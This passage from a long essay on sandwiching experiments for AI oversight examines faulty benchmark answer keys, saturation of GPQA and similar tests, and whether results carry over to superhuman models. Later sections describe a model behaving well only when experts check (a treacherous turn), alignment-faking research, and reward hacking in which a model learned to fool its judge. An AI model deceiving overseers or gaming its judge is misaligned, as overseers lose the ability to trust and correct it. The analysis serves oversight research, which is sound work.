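The expert figure rises to 74% if we leave out clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards. If non-experts reached 50% with a model's help, they would have recovered 52% of the gap to the original figure but only 40% of the gap to 74%.

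Both figures measure how often one specialist agreed with another, not accuracy in the ordinary sense. Where they disagreed, the question may have been faulty, or the specialist answering it may have lacked knowledge that the writer had. Up to about a quarter of the collected questions could therefore be faulty, but the true share is probably lower.

Many researchers use GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 questions. A question qualified if most of the non-experts got it wrong and at least one of the two experts chose the writer's answer. If the other expert chose differently, that had to be a clear mistake. This should remove most of the faulty questions. It also makes the original human scores useless as reference points for Diamond, because Rein and colleagues used those same answers to select the questions. Some of the experts will have guessed correctly and some of the non-experts will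 have been unlucky, so new experts would probably score lower on Diamond than the original ones, and new non-experts higher.

For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues had new experts check the Diamond questions. The researchers marked seven of the 198 (3.5%) as unreliable because the new experts disagreed with the question writers. For several of the seven, one of the original specialists had already expressed doubt. The new experts reviewed solutions based on the writers' explanations, which may have made them more inclined to accept the answer key, so the true share of unreliable questions is more likely to be above 3.5% than below it.

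Land and Bikel's method flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions it covered. They did not think they could judge such specialised questions, so they assumed that GPQA's labels were right and counted all six as false alarms. One of the six lists four problems with genomics data and asks which are the most common sources of errors that are hard to spot. The answer key names two of the four, and the models' leading alternative adds a third. The key could be wrong, the third problem could be a well-made trap, or experienced geneticists might disagree with one another about the answer.

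### Expert ceilings that nobody measured

GPQA measured expert accuracy, whereas the 90% expert figure used for MMLU in 2022 was only an estimate by MMLU's creators.

Errors in the answer key affect the non-experts' scores but not the experts' estimated score, so they don't cancel as described above. If real experts knew 90% of the answers and MMLU's faults acted like random wrong keys, the experts would score only about 84.4%. By this rough correction, the 2022 participants would have recovered (75.4 − 57.2) / (84.4 − 57.2), or 67% of the gap, instead of 55%. The true correction is uncertain because many of the faults are unclear questions rather than wrong keys. But the choice of expert score matters more to this estimate than the faults' effect on the participants' own scores.

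The human baseline on FrontierMath is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition in which the average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. The competition used a small and unrepresentative subset of the benchmark, and the author's best guess for a fair human baseline is somewhere between 30% and 50%. If help raised non-experts' scores from 10% to 25%, they would have recovered 75% of the gap to a 30% baseline, but 37.5% of the gap to a 50% baseline.

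One difficulty is deciding what counts as expert performance. It could reasonably mean the work of one specialist in an afternoon, the work of a team, or the best result from any of several teams, and these standards can differ greatly. Experts are also a fair reference only while their judgment is better than that of everyone else in the experiment. If non-experts with a strong model found a right answer that the experts had missed, the experiment would count it as a mistake.

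### Tasks on which qualified experts disagree

The key can be corrected only where a question has a right answer, and some of MMLU's questions may not have one as written. The law questions rely on American law without specifying it. One question in the "global facts" section is about perceived corruption in Ethiopia's political parties in 2013, and two reputable sources support different answers.

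*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. On fuzzy tasks, the kind Cotra wanted to study, reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The difficult ones are those that people systematically misjudge.

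The main example is research into whether a new AI agent is safe. Researchers can't release a dangerous agent to see what it does, so they test weaker models or artificial situations. Someone then has to judge how much each experiment reveals about the real agent. They also have to judge how much confidence all the evidence together justifies, since ten papers that share a false assumption may provide little more evidence than one.

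Experts can agree and still be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves. A panel of them would have agreed on a wrong answer key. Later experiments exposed that error, but if experts wrongly judge an AI agent safe, it might do damage before anyone could correct the mistake.

Disagreement among experts also makes scores hard to interpret. Suppose 70% of experts would answer yes to a question and 30% would answer no, and a randomly chosen expert writes the answer key. A second randomly chosen expert would match the key 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A non-expert who always gave the majority's answer would match it 70% of the time. The non-expert would seem to outscore the experts by 12 percentage points just by knowing which answer is more popular.

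Researchers could avoid this by reporting how the experts' answers were divided instead of treating one answer as the truth. That would measure how closely overseers reproduce expert opinion, which is what Cotra asked for, but it would not show whether that opinion is correct.

### Better keys, and what they still miss

Asking more experts and taking a majority vote can reduce errors, but it can't correct a mistake they all share. If three experts each get 10% of two-option questions wrong, and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is wrong on only 2.8%. Expert time is also expensive: GPQA cost about $120,000 to produce, with only two specialists checking each question.

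Experts may even disagree about which questions are faulty. Gema and colleagues had three annotators judge the same questions in five subjects and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for whether a question contained any error was 1.0 in formal logic but only 0.64 in human sexuality.

Someone can then adjudicate the disputed questions, and models increasingly help with this. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested a purely automatic version on 612 medical exam questions. Claude Opus 5.5 answered each question before rating the answer key. The researchers then told a second reviewer to defend the key wherever Claude had objected. Of 136 objections, 125 survived. Removing those questions raised the scores of all 12 tested models by two to three points and left their order almost unchanged.

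The audit included 94 questions on which all 12 models were marked wrong and at least eight gave the same answer. The objection to the answer key survived in 59 of these, so many of the keys may well be wrong. But the auditor was also a language model and may share the other models' misconceptions, so its agreement with them is weaker evidence than a doctor's would be.

Automatic searches also miss faulty questions. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested several warning signs, based on the probabilities a model gives to each option, on 373 MMLU questions. Experts had judged nine of these questions faulty, and the warning signs caught between two and four of them. Any search that starts from disagreement between models and the answer key will also miss the mistakes that the models share with the key, which are the errors that can reverse a ranking.

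Epoch AI's approach, in which AI flags questions and humans review them, is probably the most practical for now. Researchers must still decide what to do with questions that the reviewers cannot settle. Deleting them makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes the kind of question that overseers would have the most trouble with, so oversight may look easier than it is.

Planting errors avoids part of the problem, because the researchers know where they put them. The experts who worked on *FindTheFlaws* tried to make flawed solutions subtle enough to fool non-experts. But the rest of the solution could still contain an unintended mistake, and an overseer who spotted it would seem to have raised a false alarm.

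Programs and proofs can be checked without asking an expert each time. A computer can run a submitted program against a set of tests, but people have to choose the tests, and a correct program may fail badly chosen ones. SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, works this way, and an audit in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some tasks are too strict and others are vague or misleading because they come from real software projects. FrontierMath checked answers automatically from the start, but its script compared each submission with the mathematicians' solution and so reproduced their errors.

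A formal proof is a stronger check. Programs such as Lean verify every step of a proof written in a precise language, but they cannot check whether the formal statement being proved means what the mathematicians intended. The blogger thezvi makes this point about ten AI-written results in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. When OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts in October 2026, only some had Lean proofs. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the same blogger, reports that three were soon withdrawn, none of which had a Lean proof. We would expect this if formal proof catches errors, though three cases are very few.

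These checks work only on crisp tasks. For fuzzy ones, Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes. One is a task that specialists can judge easily and non-experts can't, which is sandwiching again and relies on the specialists being right. The other is a research project that people finished too recently for the model to have seen it in training. Non-experts would work through it with the model's help, and researchers would compare their conclusions with the known results. Later events would supply some of the ground truth, but experts would still have to judge whether the original project reached the right conclusion.

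## How the choice of task shapes the result

A sound answer key is only one of the things that a sandwiching experiment needs from its task. A follow-up to Cotra's proposal, also from 2021, listed four criteria:

- **A trustworthy metric.** Experts, or some other source of truth, can show whether the oversight worked.
- **A model better than its overseers.** The model can outperform the people supervising it, because they have less time, see less of the material or know less about the subject.
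- **Headroom.** Simple methods, such as training the model on the non-experts' ratings, leave plenty of room for improvement.
- **A plausible plan.** The researchers have an approach that they expect to beat the simple methods, and it is no more complicated than the problem requires.

Headroom is the hardest of these to establish, because the model must be capable of doing better while the overseers' ratings train it in the wrong direction. One test is to repeat the training with a larger model. If the larger model does no better by the experts' standard, the ratings are probably holding it back. The 2020 project on summarising Reddit posts met only a weaker version of this test. Larger models wrote better summaries, but a better training signal also greatly improved the summaries without any change in the model's ability.

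### Overseers who see only snippets

The follow-up applies the criteria to an example in which a model answers questions about a document almost as long as it can take in at once. Its overseers see only snippets of about 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and the questions require information from several parts of the document.

| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy metric | 5/5 | People who read the whole document can say whether an answer is right. |
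| Model better than overseers | 3/5 | The model is better only because of an artificial limit, and suitable questions are hard to find. |
| Headroom | 2/5 | Simple methods might already do well, and a larger model would probably do better still. |
| Plausible plan | 4/5 | Several approaches look workable. |

Suitable questions are hard to find because an easy one may be answerable from a single snippet, which makes oversight trivial, while one that draws on many passages may be too hard for the model as well.

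The suggested plan was to train three models. The first learns to judge whether a snippet supports an answer. The second searches the whole document for the snippet that the first rates as the strongest support, and the third picks an answer based on that snippet. This could fail if a passage is relevant only in light of another, or if a snippet is misleading out of context.

These scores are one person's rough judgement, but the first two point to a trade-off. Hiding most of the document makes the experiment easy to mark, because anyone can become an "expert" by reading it in full. For the same reason, however, the model's advantage is weak evidence of greater knowledge or skill.

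OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the company's newest model, reports that the model scored 96.3% on a test of finding the right items in texts of 512,000 to a million tokens. Models are therefore less likely to fail on long documents than they were in 2021, but simple methods probably leave even less room for improvement.

### What an overseer can still check

Sandwiching experiments have made people "non-expert" in four main ways. Each leaves them able to check something different:

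| What the overseer lacks | Example | What they can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | QuALITY with a five-minute limit | Whether a quotation is in the story and fits the answer | Whether a passage they haven't read changes the picture |
| The text | QuALITY with the story hidden | Whether a quotation that the software has verified supports the answer | Whether the adviser left out something important |
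| Knowledge of the subject | Surgery or evidence law | Definitions and individual facts | Whether those facts justify this conclusion in this case |
| Skill | Programming or mathematics | Whether a program fails a test, or sometimes whether one step is wrong | Whether the whole solution is correct |

A quotation is useful because the overseer needs no special ability to use it. Bowman and colleagues report that their QuALITY participants also built on what they had confirmed. Each confirmed fact left the assistant less room to invent things. Once participants knew that a character had missed a party, for example, they asked the assistant why he had missed it instead of whether he had been there.

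Recchia's participants had nothing comparable when GPT-4 recommended an operation. They had looked up facts, but deciding whether those facts called for this operation or a different one took surgical judgement, and no sentence on a website could settle that question.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls a field *witness-admitting* if wrong answers contain errors that someone can confirm by looking at a small part of the answer. Such an error might be shown by a counterexample to a mathematical claim, a test that a program fails, or two statements that contradict each other. A reader may be unable to check a 50-page proof from start to finish but still be able to check whether one particular step follows from the one before.

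QuALITY comes close to this description, since a sentence in the story can often refute an answer. Questions about surgery mostly don't fit it. This difference helps explain why people with an assistant beat the model by 9.9 points on QuALITY, while Recchia's participants scored one to six points below the model on specialist questions.

Bowman's MMLU participants could correct the assistant from their own knowledge, so the explanation may still hold even though they beat the model by 9.8 points with no text to consult. By the earlier estimate, they already knew about 43% of the answers. Recchia's participants mostly could not correct the assistant this way, since they got 55% right on two-option questions before any help, which corresponds to knowing about 10% of the answers.

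The experiments also differed in their models, their participants and whether people saw the model's answer first, so the comparison between them is loose. Kenton's study of model judges allows a cleaner comparison because it used the same judges throughout. Debate helped three of the four judges when the text was hidden, but clearly helped only one when nothing was hidden. Both comparisons suggest that success on hidden text should not count as evidence that a method works when the overseer lacks expertise.

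Tasks where the judge lacks a skill fall somewhere in between. Someone who can't program can still run a program and see it crash. But confirming even a small error takes some skill, and the judge in Kenton's formal-logic debates often lacked it.

Some methods are designed around what the overseer can check. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person accepts a model's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance were 20% and the checks were independent, a false claim would pass three of them less than 1% of the time. Such checks are hard to find. For a surgical recommendation, nobody knows how often a layperson's check would pass a false claim, and three checks of the anatomy would hardly be independent.

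### What multiple choice leaves out

Most of these experiments used questions with two or four listed answers. This format makes the answers easy to mark, but it removes three parts of the overseer's job.

Multiple-choice tasks don't test whether overseers can convey what they want, because the question already defines success and the overseer only has to pick the right answer. Someone who asks a model for a business plan or a piece of software has to explain their aims, often before they are clear about them. The 2026 study of software requirements is one of the few experiments to include this step, but its simulated user already had the finished specification.

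The second is *judging long outputs*. A long report can contain a serious mistake anywhere. Suppose it makes 50 claims and each independently has a 98% chance of being right. The chance that the whole report is correct is then 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. An overseer who does well on single questions might still be bad at choosing which of the 50 claims to check.

Multiple-choice questions can alert participants to a wrong answer when the assistant gives one that isn't among the options. In a 2022 conversation about a land sale, the assistant first replied with a legal term that was not one of the four options, so the participant could tell at once that something was wrong. Someone asking the same question in real life would have had no such warning. A list of options also helps people who know very little, because they can rule some out, ask about each one separately and sometimes guess correctly.

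Open-ended tasks are harder to mark. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) acknowledges this trade-off in describing FrontierScience, a set of expert-written questions in physics, chemistry and biology. One part has 100 olympiad-style problems with short answers. For the other part, scientists wrote 60 research tasks, each with a ten-point marking scheme. One task is to analyse how changing certain nitrogen atoms affects a nickel compound, with separate points for explaining the synthesis, spectra and reactivity, among other things.

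A solution to a research task counts as correct if it earns at least seven of the ten points, so it can still miss or misstate several things. GPT-5 did the marking because experts didn't have time to mark every response. A sandwiching experiment on these tasks would therefore need some live experts to check that they agree with GPT-5's marks. GPT-5.2, the best model at the time, scored 77% on the short-answer part and 25% on the research part. The research tasks may be harder for reasons other than their format, so the difference does not measure the effect of format.

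### Memorised questions and hand-picked people

A model may have seen a test's questions and answers during training, a problem known as *contamination*. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement suggests how large the effect could be. On ExploitBench, which measures whether models can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 78.5%. OpenAI worried that the models had already seen some of these vulnerabilities, so it built a new version from vulnerabilities discovered between June and August 2026. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%.

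The new vulnerabilities may also have been harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. But a researcher who relied on the original scores could have badly misjudged the extent of the model's knowledge.

Contamination makes oversight look less useful when the model has memorised the answer key. It may also make the model a worse assistant than its score suggests, because a model that has memorised the right letter may give a poor explanation when an overseer asks about the reasoning or about each option in turn.

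The usual protection against contamination is to keep questions private. OpenAI published 160 of the more than 700 questions in FrontierScience and held back the rest to track contamination. The question writers also discarded some tasks that OpenAI's own models had solved, which probably makes the set somewhat harder for those models than for others. Such filtering also matters for sandwiching, because questions chosen to be hard for a model give its overseers more mistakes to find than they would meet in ordinary use.

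The choice of people has just as much influence. Excluding people based on the scores under study, as Bowman and colleagues did with two strong participants, biases the result. Some of those who remain will have scored low through bad luck and would do slightly better on new questions even without help, so the help looks more effective than it is. This can't have mattered much in 2022, because the excluded MMLU participant was 27 points ahead of the others, and luck on 100 questions usually moves a score by about five points. Still, screening people on a separate set of questions is generally safer.

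### How GPQA stopped qualifying

On GPQA, models scored between the non-experts and the experts only briefly. When the benchmark came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39%, a little above the 34% that skilled non-experts had scored on the main set. In 2024, OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions for *Learning to reason with LLMs*, and found that its o1 model outscored them. OpenAI has since given the expert baseline as 70%, and reported 92% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

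By September 2026, OpenAI listed six models from three companies that scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, with GPT-6 Astra at the top. Models had passed GPQA's experts within about a year of the benchmark's release, and designing an oversight experiment, recruiting people and running it can easily take that long.

Passing the experts does not make the answer key useless straight away. The person who writes a question has more time than the person who answers it and can start from something they already know. The key can therefore be right where most experts would be wrong. But several other things stop working:

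- **Gap recovered loses its meaning.** If non-experts who start at 34% accept all of Astra's answers, they score 96%. With experts at 70%, they have recovered (96 − 34) / (70 − 34), or 172% of the gap, without doing any oversight.
- **Few mistakes remain to be caught.** Astra gets about eight of the 198 Diamond questions wrong. An overseer would have to correct its wrong answers at more than 24 times the rate at which they spoiled right ones just to break even. Collecting 100 of the model's mistakes would take about 2,500 questions of this kind.
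- **The remaining mistakes may not be mistakes.** The experts who rechecked Diamond for *FindTheFlaws* left seven questions marked as unreliable. These could account for most of the eight, although OpenAI's table does not show which questions Astra got wrong.
- **Nobody can judge what lies outside the key.** If the model gives an unusual argument for its answer, an expert who is less accurate than the model may be unable to say whether the argument is sound.

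Other benchmarks share this problem with GPQA. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks, meaning that the best models' scores had become too similar to distinguish the models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites this result and adds that writing and checking new questions takes too much time and money to keep up with the models.

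Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions on more than 100 subjects, may also be getting too easy for leading models. Jiang and colleagues chose it for their oversight experiment in July 2026 partly because those models scored only about 20 to 40%. Two months later, OpenAI's table listed four models with scores between 57.2% and 65.0%. Those four could use tools, so the figures are not directly comparable, but anyone planning an experiment can expect models to keep getting fewer questions wrong.

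### Tasks where experts may still be ahead

Open-ended research and professional work are the most obvious candidates for sandwiching. In OpenAI's September 2026 table, Astra scores 37.1% on a genetics benchmark, 49.3% on medicinal chemistry, 60.3% on a broader set of life-science tasks and 63.4% on professional health questions. The table has no expert scores, so a low score may only mean that the marking is strict or the tasks are very hard, as on FrontierMath, where even teams of people solved few of the problems. Researchers would have to test experts on the same tasks before calling any of them a sandwiching task.

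The answer is clearer for programming contests, because people have already competed in them. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, analysed results from ALE-Bench, which has 40 contests on optimisation problems such as finding efficient routes or schedules. Five models succeeded on 39 of the 40 problems when the standard was the median human contestant, but 73% of the 95 models released since the start of 2026 did not succeed on any when the standard was the winner of each contest.

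In programming contests, many models perform better than an ordinary contestant but worse than the best one. A sandwiching experiment could have ordinary contestants oversee a model and use the winning solutions as the expert benchmark. The overseers would be skilled programmers, unlike the people in Cotra's example, who can't code, but they may be closer to the people who will supervise capable models at work.

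Researchers can also create a gap between the overseer and the model, however capable the model is, by hiding information from the overseer. In QuALITY, the overseer judges answers about a story without being allowed to read it, so the task is still usable for sandwiching long after models passed the experts on GPQA. But the overseer is missing the story rather than expertise, so results on QuALITY are less informative about gaps in expertise.

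### Keeping an experiment going without better experts

Using a weaker model can restore the gap. Experts can still judge its work, and it makes enough mistakes for people to find. But its mistakes may be cruder than those of current models, so a method that catches them could fail on newer models.

Another option is to strengthen the expert group by using teams of specialists or giving them days instead of minutes. Three chemists with a week and a laboratory might do at least as well as Astra on a GPQA question where a single chemist might do worse. But *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the hardest test questions depend on a few elite specialists, and that hiring more annotators does not replace them. As models improve, fewer people are qualified to serve as the experts, and each answer costs more.

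A third way is to use forecasting questions, which can be marked once the outcome is known. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) describes a benchmark of questions about scientific results that researchers established later. Nobody has to be better than the model to mark such questions, and if the results came out after the model was trained, the answers can't have been in its training text. As the title suggests, however, models that reason well about science do not reliably forecast its results. If a model is no better at forecasting than its overseers, the task fails the second of the four criteria. Forecasts also come true partly by chance, so an experiment would need many of them to show whether the overseers had judged well.

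Some tasks produce results that non-experts can measure. Anyone can time two programs and say which is faster, even if both are faster than any program a person has written. Dong and colleagues recommend scoring models on such measurements instead of on whether they pass a fixed threshold. On ALE-Bench, the ten best models could not be told apart by whether they beat the median contestant, but their contest scores separated them into three groups.

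When a task's result can be measured, researchers could hide the measurement from the overseers and use it to score their decisions. But such tasks need human oversight least, because the measurement could be used to train the model directly, which is also why Cotra set aside Go. They are also uncommon. Dong and colleagues found that the test compared a measured quantity with a threshold in 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, and in none of the tasks they sampled from three other benchmarks.

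Researchers can also learn from old questions that the models all answer correctly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested whether the way a model solves easy problems predicts how it will do on harder ones. A judge model compared pairs of correct solutions, and using its comparisons cut the prediction error to about a fifth of the error from scores alone. The method sometimes failed when a new kind of model appeared, and judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. Researchers could use it to decide whether a model is likely to be too strong for a planned experiment, but not to grade answers that no expert can grade.

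Marro and colleagues go furthest by dropping the answer key. One model writes a mathematics question and answers it, and the question is kept only if no other model can find a valid fault in it or in the answer. Other models then answer the question, and the model that wrote it tries to show a specific error in each answer. Judge models rule on the alleged error, and people decide when the judges disagree. An answer counts as correct if no alleged error is upheld. The resulting rankings of eight models were stable and agreed well with those from conventional benchmarks.

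Scoring answers by whether they survive criticism from other models works for comparing models, but it would be a poor replacement for the experts in a sandwiching experiment. An answer can survive because it is right or because no critic noticed the error, and the critics may miss the same errors as the model that wrote it. The procedure is also itself a method of oversight, in which weaker judges rely on stronger models to point out mistakes, so using it to score a debate or a set of critiques would show only whether two similar methods agree.

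## Whether the gap resembles the one between humans and superhuman systems

Sandwiching experiments are meant to show how people can supervise models that outperform every human. But they need experts to grade the results, so they can only study models that some people still outperform. The results so far therefore matter only if methods that work on these models also work on models that surpass the best humans.

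### Cotra's argument

Cotra gave her reasons for expecting this in an appendix to *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. She was very unsure what oversight would look like once a model was better than everyone at a fuzzy task, such as picking stocks, and she offered her view as a starting assumption. It has three premises:

1. The method used none of the experts' knowledge. Researchers kept it out of all the tools that helped the non-experts.
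2. Similar methods worked in several fields, and for people at several levels of skill.
3. Nothing special happens when a model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better.

If all three hold, the method should probably keep working, and researchers could do most of the development while experts can still check it.

The first premise matters because the experts' knowledge is no longer sufficient once the model surpasses them. The second makes it less likely that the method succeeded by luck or through a trick that suits one subject. The third is that a method that works while the model is below expert level will keep working once the model is above it. Cotra gave no evidence for this, saying only that she saw no particular reason to expect a failure at that point.

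The argument also covers only a small step. Someone would have to repeat it many times to reach a system far beyond the best humans. If a method had a 95% chance of working at each step, it would have only about a 60% chance of working through ten steps.

### How expert knowledge gets in

In Bowman and colleagues' protocol, the non-experts get no help from the experts, but the researchers use the experts' verdicts to decide which methods to keep. Suppose a team tests ten versions of a method on 100 questions each, and every version would get 70% right in the long run. Chance typically moves a score by four or five points, so the best of the ten will score about 77% on average. On new questions, it would average 70%.

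Picking one version out of ten can add very little medical knowledge, because the choice conveys no more information than three or four yes-or-no answers. It mainly makes the method look better than it is, and testing the chosen version once on a new task would correct that.

A new task would not remove the expert knowledge already in the model. The participants are not allowed to open a medical journal, but they can question a model that was trained on more medical research than any clinician has read. When the model explains a diagnosis in plain words, it can draw on explanations doctors have written for patients, but no such explanations exist for a discovery that no human has made.

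Burns and colleagues list "pretraining leakage" as one way their weak-to-strong experiments differ from the problem they want to solve. Their models had very probably seen simple science questions like those in the tests. A superhuman model may instead learn its most important abilities without seeing a person use them, for example through trial and error. Burns and colleagues expect such abilities to be harder to bring out, so their results may be too optimistic. They suspect leakage inflates the results of prompting more than the results of further training. If so, it is a particular problem for sandwiching, because most sandwiching experiments only let people prompt the model.

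They also report a small test that points the other way. AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervised newer models that had learned from unlabelled images, and the newer models classified images much better than AlexNet did. A weak supervisor can therefore bring out an ability that a model did not get by imitating people's answers. But people can recognise objects in photographs well, so the test did not involve a superhuman ability.

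Taken literally, the first premise is false in every experiment with a language model. This may be only a limited problem, however, because future models will also be trained on what experts wrote. Their overseers will have the same help with everything humans already know, and will lack it only for the part of an answer that goes beyond that knowledge.

### How many tasks, and which people

No method has yet met the second premise. *Confirmation bias* notes that other research on people working with AI found that the benefits depend heavily on the task, and the same is true in the oversight experiments. People who chatted with a model did better than the model on exam questions and stories in 2022, but not on specialist questions about law and surgery. Debate has worked best when the judge could not see the text.

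Researchers have also done little to vary the overseers. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-graders supervise today's strongest models, to see whether the results resemble those of their own experiments. This would also be a useful sandwiching experiment. Researchers can widen the gap by choosing less skilled overseers, even though they can't find better experts than the best. If the same method worked for ten-year-olds, adults with no training and students of the subject, that would be evidence that it doesn't depend on the overseer's skill.

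The range of tasks is harder to extend, because a sandwiching task must have experts who agree. A commenter on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* objected that people broadly agree on how to judge medical advice, but not on the ethical questions raised by building AI that does good things and not bad ones. Even success in ten fields with settled standards would be weak evidence of success in a field without them.

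Cotra also wanted researchers to show that the human work would not grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times bigger, or if each task took 10 or 100 times longer. *Confirmation bias* is a bad sign, since 20 minutes of research per question was already too little to improve on the model's answers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports finding no literature on how people could keep up with AI systems that produce work in bulk, such as the code and experiments for AI research. It also reports finding no documented case of a leading AI company using one of these oversight protocols in production.

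Bowman and colleagues set a stricter standard than Cotra's second premise, because they want a method to succeed on the first attempt. Only first attempts on new tasks count toward this standard, and it takes many of them to show that a method is reliable. Ten first attempts without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. A hundred would lower that limit to 3%. Both limits assume that future tasks resemble the tested ones. Bowman and colleagues say only that success would suggest the methods are adequate in some important ways.

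### What changes above the best humans

There is a strong case for Cotra's third premise. Someone who knows nothing about surgery is far below both a good surgeon and the best one, so they couldn't tell a model slightly better than the best surgeon from one slightly worse. Once the model surpasses the best surgeon, only the experts' check is lost, and the method never relied on it.

The gap between laypeople and experts may differ in one way from the gap between humans and superhuman models. Experts have named the concepts that laypeople lack, written textbooks about them, and could teach them, but a superhuman model may use concepts that no human has. Cotra's example is AlphaGo Zero, which probably makes moves that top Go players could not reliably recognise as good.

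Several proposed methods have a model explain itself in terms its overseers understand. In a sandwiching experiment, we know that such an explanation exists because the experts are human and learned the subject. If a model surpasses the experts, one may not exist, or may take longer to learn than anyone has time for. When Cotra discussed a draft of her post with other researchers, she doubted that tools for inspecting a model's inner workings would help where people don't share the model's concepts.

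Overseers of newer models may also lose the ability to read their reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can check it. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), oversight scales well only if the written reasoning is what produced the answer. The paper warns that more training on outcomes alone may push this text away from language people can follow, because nothing in the training rewards readability. Sandwiching could test this prediction. If it is correct, overseers would start to do worse, while experts could still mark the results.

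Burns and colleagues also list imitation. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. If developers train such a model on human judgments, it may learn to give the answers its overseers would give instead of using its greater ability. Weak-to-strong experiments reproduce this problem only partly, because nobody had trained the strong model to imitate the weak one. Sandwiching with human participants comes closer, since language models have already learned from human writing.

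All of these changes could be gradual. A model slightly better than the best mathematicians would presumably still use mostly familiar mathematics. The method could therefore fail even if Cotra is right that nothing special happens at the level of the best humans. Her premise rules out a sudden collapse there, but not a slow decline that begins below that level and continues past it.

### A model that can tell when experts are checking

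Deception could produce a sudden change. Researchers call it a *treacherous turn* when a model behaves well because it knows it is in training, then causes serious harm once it knows it is not. In sandwiching, experts check the results of every experiment, but they will be absent in the situation the experiment is meant to represent. A model that could distinguish the two situations might behave well only when it expected experts to check. The experiment would then give the same result whether or not the non-experts had any control over the model.

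Cotra accepted this as a weakness of her proposal, but thought smaller cases would likely come before a full treacherous turn. Researchers could look for tasks where these "mini-treacheries" were most likely and study them while models were still too weak to do catastrophic harm. She added that most other kinds of safety research did not address the problem directly either, and that much of the risk from AI comes from more ordinary failures.

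Her prediction has some support. Engels, Baek and colleagues cite 2024 research by Greenblatt and colleagues as showing that powerful systems might appear aligned while hiding what they know or intend. But the cases researchers find are the ones that models hid badly. A long series of caught deceptions could mean that the detection methods work, or that the successful deceptions are missing from the record. Planting a known number of deceptive models would help researchers tell which, though it would test only the kinds of deception that people know how to plant.

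### What MIRI's researchers said in 2021

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger commented on Cotra's draft in March 2021. Both were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Cotra found Yudkowsky, who is known for his pessimism about AI, much more positive than she had expected.

He thought sandwiching could lead researchers to the important problem of how to use a very capable system to search for good outputs without it finding ones that fool people instead. Researchers could look for a solution that protects people who are easy to fool, then have people who are harder to fool check whether it worked. He considered this a meaningful check as long as the researchers did not try too many times, the system was not too capable, and it did not anticipate the second group.

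Yudkowsky thought Cotra's argument for going further needed far more caution. In his view, success in an experiment might depend on conditions that a more powerful system would break:

- The model may have been too weak to understand human psychology in detail.
- The researchers may have applied only a little optimisation, so that the model never searched hard for answers that would get past its overseers.
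- The tasks in training and in testing may have been alike, whereas a very capable system would change the world it acts in.

He did not call the research useless, but he wanted researchers to list the conditions in their experiment that might have been necessary for its success. This is a reasonable request, and few studies so far have met it thoroughly. The second condition has already turned out to matter. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the model trained without a critic eventually learned to fool its judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

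Much of the discussion was about whether to look inside the model. Yudkowsky worried mainly that nobody knew what GPT-3 was "thinking", and he had more hope for work on finding out than for better training signals from outside. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, argued that overseers who can see a model's reasoning can select for models that get the right answer for the right reason, which should make deception less likely. Cotra worried that selecting models for looking good under an inspection tool might produce models that merely look good under it, so she preferred to keep the tools out of training. Hubinger thought this risk was manageable because he expected the training process to be too crude to trick a good overseer very often. But he thought that once a model was deceptive and actively trying to trick the tools, it would be too late.

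Hubinger also doubted that useful tasks were the right place to start. He thought getting GPT-3 to give good medical advice would take a lot of medicine-specific engineering that would teach researchers little about alignment in general. He preferred that people work directly on making models answer honestly. Cotra replied that this goal would lead people to correct errors they could already notice, and that the interesting part was getting a model to be better than its overseers at something. Hubinger said this made him more convinced that her proposal was a good idea, though he still expected a lot of wasted engineering.

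### The business owner and the lawyer

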